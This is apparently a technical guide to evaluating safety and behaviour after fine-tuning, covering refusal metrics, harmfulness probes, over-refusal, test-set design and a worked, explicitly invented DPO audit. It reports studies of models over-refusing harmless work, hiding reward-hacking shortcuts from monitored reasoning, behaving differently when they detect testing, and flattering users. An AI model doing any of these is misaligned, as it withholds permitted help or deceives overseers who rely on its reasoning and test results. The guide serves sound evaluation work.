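Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting the perplexity of the answers, which is high when another language model assigns the text low probability. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* uses perplexity in its main measure, counting a refusal only if its perplexity under the original model is below 50. Perplexity won't catch every broken answer, since a sentence repeated twenty times is easy to predict and can score well.

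Labeling unusable answers separately and keeping them in the total is safer than discarding them. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and complies with 10. After fine-tuning, it refuses 50, complies with the same 10 and answers the other 40 with single letters. If the evaluator discards the unusable answers, the harmful compliance rate appears to rise from 10% to 17%. If the evaluator keeps all 100 requests in the denominator, the rate stays at 10%, and the 40% of answers that are unusable can be seen as a separate problem.

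### Refusals that weaken while the internal signal survives

If a fine-tuned model refuses less, it may have lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, or it may still represent the distinction but act on it less. These failures need different fixes, and we can't distinguish them by refusal rate alone. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) looked inside the models to tell which failure had occurred.

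Researchers fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on harmless data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. The increases came mostly from general instruction data. Training on math or medical questions changed little, except that math weakened refusals in OLMo 2 13B.

The researchers had first trained *probes* on each original model. A probe here is a logistic regression that predicts from a model's internal activations whether a request is harmful. They froze the probes and applied them to the fine-tuned versions at two positions. One was the last token of the request. The other was the last token of the chat template, where the model computes the first word of its answer. For each position, they measured how far apart the probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests were:

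$$d'=\frac{\text{mean score, harmful}-\text{mean score, harmless}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}.$$

*Retention* is the fine-tuned model's $d'$ divided by the original model's, so 1 means the probe separates the two kinds of request as well as it did before fine-tuning. The table gives medians.

| Retention | Refusals kept (54 versions) | Refusals weakened (84 versions) |
|---|---|---|
| End of the request | 1.01 | 1.03 |
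| Just before the answer | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Just before the answer, probe for request length | 0.72 | 0.58 |

At the end of the request, the scores of harmful and harmless requests remained separated in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. An intact internal signal is therefore no evidence that a model still refuses. Just before the answer, the scores of harmful requests had moved toward those of harmless ones, especially for the requests the model went on to answer. Fine-tuning also weakened the control in the bottom row, a probe for request length, at that position. Some loss there is therefore normal, but the harmfulness signal followed the refusals much more closely than the length signal did.

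Even the signal just before the answer doesn't determine whether the model refuses. In Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning lowered the signal for a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home from 0.97 to 0.30, on a scale where the original model averages 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones. The model still declined the request, but with a warning instead of a stock refusal. The signal may be more useful as an early warning that refusals are weakening. In runs that ended with weakened refusals, half of the separation between harmful and harmless requests was gone after 25 of 200 training steps, when harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points.

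Cao and colleagues conclude that every version with weakened refusals still carried the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. This is well supported for their own test requests, but those were easy to separate because the harmful and harmless ones came from different sources. On requests from other datasets, retention at the end of the request was 0.84 in the versions with weakened refusals. But on those requests, the probe's original threshold flagged only 27% to 51% of the harmful ones in the *original* models, so a developer who wanted to use the probe as a monitor, as they suggest, would have to recalibrate it first. The study also doesn't establish that the models use the information the probe reads.

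The researchers suggest reporting a frozen probe's result beside the refusal rate. The result can be used to rank versions of one model, but its values aren't comparable between models. For example, five Gemma versions whose compliance had risen by at most 8 points had lower retention (0.42 to 0.50) than Qwen3 32B versions whose compliance had risen by 11 to 20 points.

### The cost on harmless requests

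A model can reach a perfect refusal rate by refusing everything. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, came close to this with a version of Llama 3 8B whose safety training had been removed. They fine-tuned it on harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed with about 22,000 harmless examples from Alpaca. In another run, they replaced the Alpaca examples with 248 harmless requests made by removing the harmful content from the training requests.

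| | Before | With Alpaca | With matched requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests not refused (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Math problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database (SQL) tasks refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Harmless requests that look harmful, refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Paper's combined score (lower is better) | 89.95 | 90.04 | 32.90 |

With Alpaca, the model went from refusing almost nothing to refusing almost everything, and the combined score barely changed. The paper calls this score an average, but the figures are the sum of two average error rates, one on harmful requests and one on harmless ones. In any such total, a drop in one error rate can hide a rise in the other, so both rates have to be reported separately.

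Xue and colleagues identified refusals by phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so the top row counts all answers without such a phrase, harmful or not. This method is too crude to measure small differences, but its errors can't explain a jump from 0% to 95.8% on math problems.

The paper's explanation is that the model learns to associate refusing with harmless parts of harmful requests, such as "Can you help me". To test this, the researchers removed the harmful content from the training requests, then reworded the cleaned-up requests in three steps, each further from the original. After a training run that gave the harmful data a fifth of the weight in the loss, the model refused 71% of the cleaned-up requests and 71%, 64% and 45% of the successive rewordings. Before training, it had refused at most 4% of any group. Resemblance to the training requests matters, but it can hardly be the whole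 explanation, because math problems look nothing like them.

Most tests of over-refusal use harmless requests that sound dangerous. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes the best-known benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench, this way and argues for analyzing over-refusal and harmful compliance together. Google DeepMind also tracks refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful, separately from unsafe answers to harmful prompts. A test set needs ordinary requests too, because refusal rates on the two kinds of harmless request can differ widely. In the last column of the table, the same model refused 59% of the harmless requests that look harmful and 1% of the math problems.

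### When a model mentions less

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, developers also read that reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Training can remove these signs without removing the misbehavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of earning the reward without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

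*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) also quotes a finding from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common during the run. If these features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, even though a count of suspicious words suggested a large improvement.

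In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. This was one small run and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over. Evaluators can still catch the problem in other models by inspecting the solutions for shortcuts, without relying on the reasoning.

A study on the forum LessWrong used DPO to make two models say less often that they may be being tested, then measured whether their behavior also changed. Both models had been built to act differently during tests: one, based on Llama, added type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code, and the other, based on Qwen3 32B, flattered the user.

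For each model, the researchers made about 500 preference pairs. The rejected response was the model's own reasoning, and the chosen response was the same reasoning with the sentences about a possible test removed. The pairs ended before the answer, so DPO never trained on answers directly.

| | Type-hint model | Flattering model, two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| States that it may be under test, during tests | 22% → about 0% | 99% → 67% |
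| Shows the trained behavior during tests | 14% → 3% | Steady at 86% to 89% |
| Shows it outside tests | 6% → 1% | 10% → 29% |

In the type-hint model, the behavior changed along with the reasoning, and type hints became rarer during tests. Some of that drop may reflect a general change in coding style, since type hints also became rarer outside tests, but the gap between the two settings shrank from 8 points to 2. The flattering model still flattered after training. About 23% of its answers during tests were flattering and didn't mention testing, compared with none before. Plans for misconduct, such as sabotage or deception, also became more common in its reasoning, rising from 8% to 25%, although the training pairs didn't target such plans.

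The researchers attribute the difference to how the models were built. The flattering model had extra training to flatter when tested, even with its reasoning switched off. Before DPO, it still flattered about 100% of the time without reasoning, while the other model's use of type hints fell to its normal rate. Developers can switch off reasoning in their own models before fine-tuning to check for the same pattern. If the behavior persists, cleaner written reasoning after fine-tuning is poor evidence that the behavior is gone. These results come from two specially built models, so they don't establish which pattern is more common in ordinary ones.

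### A minimum test set

The failures above suggest what a test set has to contain. The sizes here are a reasonable minimum for one fine-tuning run, but testing for rare failures requires a larger set.

| Part | Size | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 300 | Harmful help |
| Borderline requests | 200 | Blanket refusals where a careful answer would be better |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | 200 | Refusals set off by wording |
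| Ordinary requests | 200 | Refusals that have spread to everyday use |
| Paraphrases | Three each for 100 of the requests above | Behavior tied to familiar wording |
| Other languages | 100 of the requests above in each main user language | Safety that holds only in English |
| Capability check | An existing benchmark, plus the share of unusable answers | Damage that distorts the safety scores |

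LinguaSafe, one of the two datasets in *SHARD*, is a useful template for the first few rows. It covers 12 languages and gives each request a harm level from 0 (harmless) to 3 (highly harmful). Results need to be separate for each level because only 297 of the 3,267 English requests are at level 0. A model that refused all 297 would lose only 9 points on an overall average.

Borderline requests need their own scoring rule because refusing them isn't always right. For each request, the evaluator can write down what a good answer should provide and what it should leave out. Coders then score each answer on both points, so an answer that declines the dangerous part and helps with the rest gets credit.

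Paraphrases should vary in tone as well as vocabulary. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) tested its models on 296 harmful requests, first asked directly and then under pressure. It compared harmful answers under pressure only on requests that both models had refused when asked directly. Without that restriction, the comparison would confuse resistance to pressure with differences in what each model ordinarily refuses. The paper included repetitive and uncertain answers in the total but counted them as neither harmful answers nor refusals. A model that became incoherent would therefore have a lower rate of harmful answers without refusing more, so evaluators should also report the share of repetitive and uncertain answers.

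The language tests are easy to neglect. The studies by Vishnubhotla et al. and Cao et al. used only English, so neither shows what happened to safety in other languages. With 100 requests per language, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the test can detect a large drop but not a small one. Someone fluent in each language should check some of the judge's verdicts, because a judge that works well in English may not work well in Thai.

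The capability check should include the share of answers the model fails to finish. In the forum study, the flattering model failed to finish 0.2% of its answers before training, 12.2% after two epochs and 58.7% after five. The researchers excluded unfinished answers from the behavior rates and didn't draw conclusions from the five-epoch version.

The developer runs both models on the whole set under the same settings and applies the paired tests for generated answers to each part separately. Comparing two training recipes also requires several training runs of each. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, runs with the same model and data but different random seeds differed in harmful compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

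Coders can label each response to a harmful request with the same study's four categories, which are refusal, deflection (a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance and incoherent text. A separate harmfulness rating then shows which compliant answers are harmful. Human reviewers should start with answers where the label and the rating conflict, such as a refusal rated harmful. Either at least one of the two is wrong, or the model declined and then helped.

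## A worked audit of one fine-tuning run

The run in this section and all its numbers are invented. A developer used DPO with $\beta=0.1$ to train a support assistant to ask what a customer means when a request is ambiguous. Before training, the developer set aside 1,000 preference pairs and 500 new ambiguous requests. The audit starts with checks that need only log-probabilities and ends with checks that need someone to read answers, because the early results show what to look for when reading.

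### The log and the held-out pairs

On the held-out pairs, the loss fell from 0.693 to 0.58, and reward accuracy was 68%. TRL's log doesn't include ranking accuracy, but Hugging Face lists token accuracy, the share of tokens in the chosen responses that are the model's first choice. A uniform change of token temperature can't affect this metric. It rose only from 61.0% to 61.3%, which suggests that few of the model's first choices changed, although gains and losses could have cancelled out.

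The saved log-probabilities show that ranking accuracy rose from 55.0% to 57.5%:

| Cell | Pairs | With positive margin | Mean loss | Share of total loss drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed right | 530 | 330 | 0.619 | 35% |
| Stayed wrong | 405 | 305 | 0.530 | 58% |
| Turned right | 45 | 45 | 0.450 | 10% |
| Turned wrong | 20 | 0 | 0.850 | −3% |

The net gain of 25 correct rankings is probably real, since it is about three times its standard error. However, flips account for only 7% of the drop in loss. Most of the drop comes from sub-threshold shifts on pairs the model still ranks wrongly. A final ranking accuracy of 57.5% is not unusual for DPO. Yuan and colleagues report 55.9% for a Llama 3 8B model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, and 60.4% with their own method, HyPO.

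The scale-only baseline shows how much of the drop uniform sharpening could explain. If all reference log-ratios had the same size, the best single rescaling would reach a loss of

$$-0.55\log 0.55-0.45\log 0.45=0.688$$

and a reward accuracy of 55%. That is 0.005 of the 0.113 drop, or about 4%. A real audit would fit the baseline to the saved log-ratios. The 35% of the drop from pairs that were already right is uneven growth in confidence, which the baseline misses.

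The average implicit reward is −0.1 for chosen responses and −0.4 for rejected ones, so both became less likely. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations for a tool-using agent and found that a positive chosen reward was a better guide to the best checkpoint than the margin or reward accuracy. Because the chosen reward here is negative, the developer samples 20 answers from each model to the 50 prompts whose chosen responses lost the most probability. Blind coders find the tuned model's answers no worse, so the drop in probability looks harmless.

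### Scores and length

The mean reward-model score rises by 1.2, or 0.8 standard deviations of the reference model's scores on the same prompt. If the reward model were calibrated and the gain were the same on every prompt, the fine-tuned model would have a 77% win rate. An independent judge prefers the fine-tuned model's answers on only 62% of 500 prompts, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.5. Either the reward model's score differences are too large or a few prompts account for much of the gain. The median gain would help distinguish between these explanations.

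When a rewriting model brings both answers to the same length, the tuned model's win rate falls from 62% to 53%. Each rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so 62% is clearly better than an even split, but 53% is not. Matching the lengths removes three quarters of the tuned model's advantage, though customers may still find the extra text useful.

### Decisions and the verdict

On the 500 ambiguous requests, 40 decisions flip toward asking and 22 flip away, a net gain of 3.6 percentage points (McNemar's test, $p \approx 0.03$). Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends also reporting the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. Here that is 4.4 points, more than the observed gain.

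A gain that barely passes a test this small is likely to be an overestimate. Kaplan saw the estimated change in one trait shrink from 18 points in a preliminary run to 12 in a follow-up with new questions. The developer should repeat the test on at least 750 new requests, and with a second training run that uses a different random seed.

The developer also tests 200 clear requests, where the assistant should not ask questions. After fine-tuning, it starts asking needlessly on five and stops on three. This one-point increase is well within the noise, but a nonsignificant result doesn't show that the rate stayed the same. Kaplan's remedy is an *equivalence bound*, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. Here it is about ±3.3 points, so the test can't rule out a 3-point increase in needless questions. On the safety test set, the two models differ no more than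 repeat runs of the same model do.

We conclude that fine-tuning produced a small real change in the intended direction, and that most of the apparent quality gain is tied to length. The developer can say that the assistant probably asks slightly more often when it should. The 62% win rate, the 1.2-point reward gain and the lower loss don't justify a stronger claim.

### From patterns to verdicts

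One run can match several rows of this table, as the invented one does.

| Pattern of results | Verdict | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The loss falls, the scale-only baseline reproduces most of the gain, and decisions stay the same | Pure confidence | Keep the new model only if better calibration or more consistent sampling is useful; otherwise change the data before training longer |
| Reward accuracy beats the predictions for both sharpening and flattening, but few rankings flip | Sub-threshold shift | Check the labels of pairs that stayed wrong, then try a stronger reference model or pairs sampled from the current model |
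| Scores and win rates rise, but most of the gain disappears at equal length and style | Length or style | Count facts and errors in the answers; if the extra text is padding, change the data or the reward |
| Flips favor the intended decision on new prompts, and other decisions stay the same | Real intended change | Repeat with more prompts and a second seed, then release and keep monitoring |
| Decisions change outside the target, whatever the loss and scores do | Real unintended change | Stop the release, find the training examples or reward responsible, and add the failure to the test set |

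For sub-threshold shifts, Chen and colleagues suggest the two remedies in the table. HyPO, which pushes harder on misranked pairs, is another option if the labels are reliable. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead gives misranked pairs less weight. It also beats DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, so flipping more rankings shouldn't be a goal in itself.

Length is hard to control during training. Singhal and colleagues tried several changes to PPO. On WebGPT, scaling rewards by a running mean and standard deviation cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the resulting model won 49% of comparisons against standard PPO. On RLCD, a model trained with the same change won only 41%. Subtracting a length penalty made training fail in two of the three settings.

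*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports better results from rescaling rewards within each group of answers. Qwen3-8B's score on Arena-Hard-Auto rose from 77.2 to 92.8, while its average answer grew only from 1,171 to 1,178 tokens. With ordinary GRPO, its answers averaged 2,343 tokens.

Unintended changes are the easiest to miss because the planned tests may all look good. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. Offline evaluations had generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. It now commits to blocking a release over such behavior even when the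 metrics look good.

A test can also miss a change that appears only under other settings. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a control model trained only on correct advice. One test measured how often the models declined options that would expand their own resources or access. With step-by-step reasoning on, the two models differed by 1.2 points, which is within the noise. With reasoning off, the model trained on harmful advice declined 30.4 points less often than the control. It gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off. If the support assistant's operator might disable reasoning to save money, the developer has to test both settings.

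### When log-probabilities are unavailable

Some commercial models are available only through an interface that returns text, perhaps with log-probabilities for a few top tokens. An evaluator then can't fill in the four cells or calculate implicit rewards. Win rates, length checks and flip tables still work because they need only generated answers. If the interface lets the evaluator set the temperature, sampling the reference model at several temperatures gives a rough substitute for the scale-only baseline.

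When the log-probabilities of the top few tokens are available, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) offers an inexpensive test of whether a model changed at all. The evaluator requests a single token from each version many times and averages each token's log-probability. If a token is missing from a reply, the evaluator uses the lowest log-probability in that reply instead. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between the two versions' averages. Shuffling the version labels shows how large a difference chance alone would produce. When only text is available, *You've Changed* (2025) compares the distributions of psycholinguistic features in the two models' outputs. Both methods detect a change but don't show whether it matters.

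*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method an evaluator can use to find out what changed. The original and fine-tuned models answer the same prompts, grouped by topic. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from one group and proposes a description of how the two models differ. A second language model then uses the description to guess which model wrote each new answer. The evaluator keeps the descriptions that help the second model guess better than chance, after correcting for the number of descriptions tested.

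The method recovered all 36 personas the researchers had planted through prompts. It also found side effects in a Llama 3 8B model after they edited ten facts in it. A standard yes-or-no test showed almost no change, but the edited model drifted into unrelated material about Albania and the USSR. One of the edited facts concerned Tirana, Albania's capital. Each description cost about nine cents to produce and test. However, the method examines typical answers, so it can miss rare failures, and it finds only differences that the chosen prompts bring out.

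Without log-probabilities, the noise from sampling also becomes harder to remove. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a test with right-or-wrong answers in which the success rate varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Averaging $K$ answers per question multiplies the variance of the overall score by

$$\frac{1+2/K}{3},$$

so two answers remove a third of the variance, four remove half, and no number can remove more than two thirds. Lowering the temperature to zero doesn't help. In this example, it leaves the variance as high as with one ordinary sample, and further samples can no longer reduce it. More questions help in either case, and usually more than a better judge would, since the automatic classifier accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in Kaplan's comparisons.

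### What a report should contain

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting template for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which covers AI evaluations more generally, are good starting points. Both include how the evaluators scored answers and how uncertain the results are. A report on a fine-tuning run should also help readers tell changed decisions from changed confidence, so it should include:

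- The reference model, training data, method, $\beta$ and number of training runs, and how the developer chose the checkpoint.
- The system prompt, temperature, length limit and reasoning setting in training, testing and deployment. In the tool-agent study, a version trained without a prompt that it received in deployment lowered the average reward from 0.349 to 0.296.
- The four-cell table, with reward accuracy, ranking accuracy before and after training, the scale-only baseline, and the changes in chosen and rejected log-probabilities shown separately.
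- Raw and length-matched win rates, average answer lengths, and whether the scorer also supplied the training reward.
- The number of prompts, flips in both directions, the difference with its confidence interval, and the results of repeat runs. Miller found that treating related prompts, such as translations of one question, as independent made standard errors up to three times too small.
- For every result of "no change", the largest change that the test could have missed.
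- The judge, the benchmark and the share of unusable answers, since Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that all three can alter a conclusion about safety.
- All the comparisons the developer made, including those that showed nothing. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, corrects for the full number of comparisons, so a developer can't make a lucky result look stronger by leaving the others out.
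- A few full answers from both models, including some of the losses.
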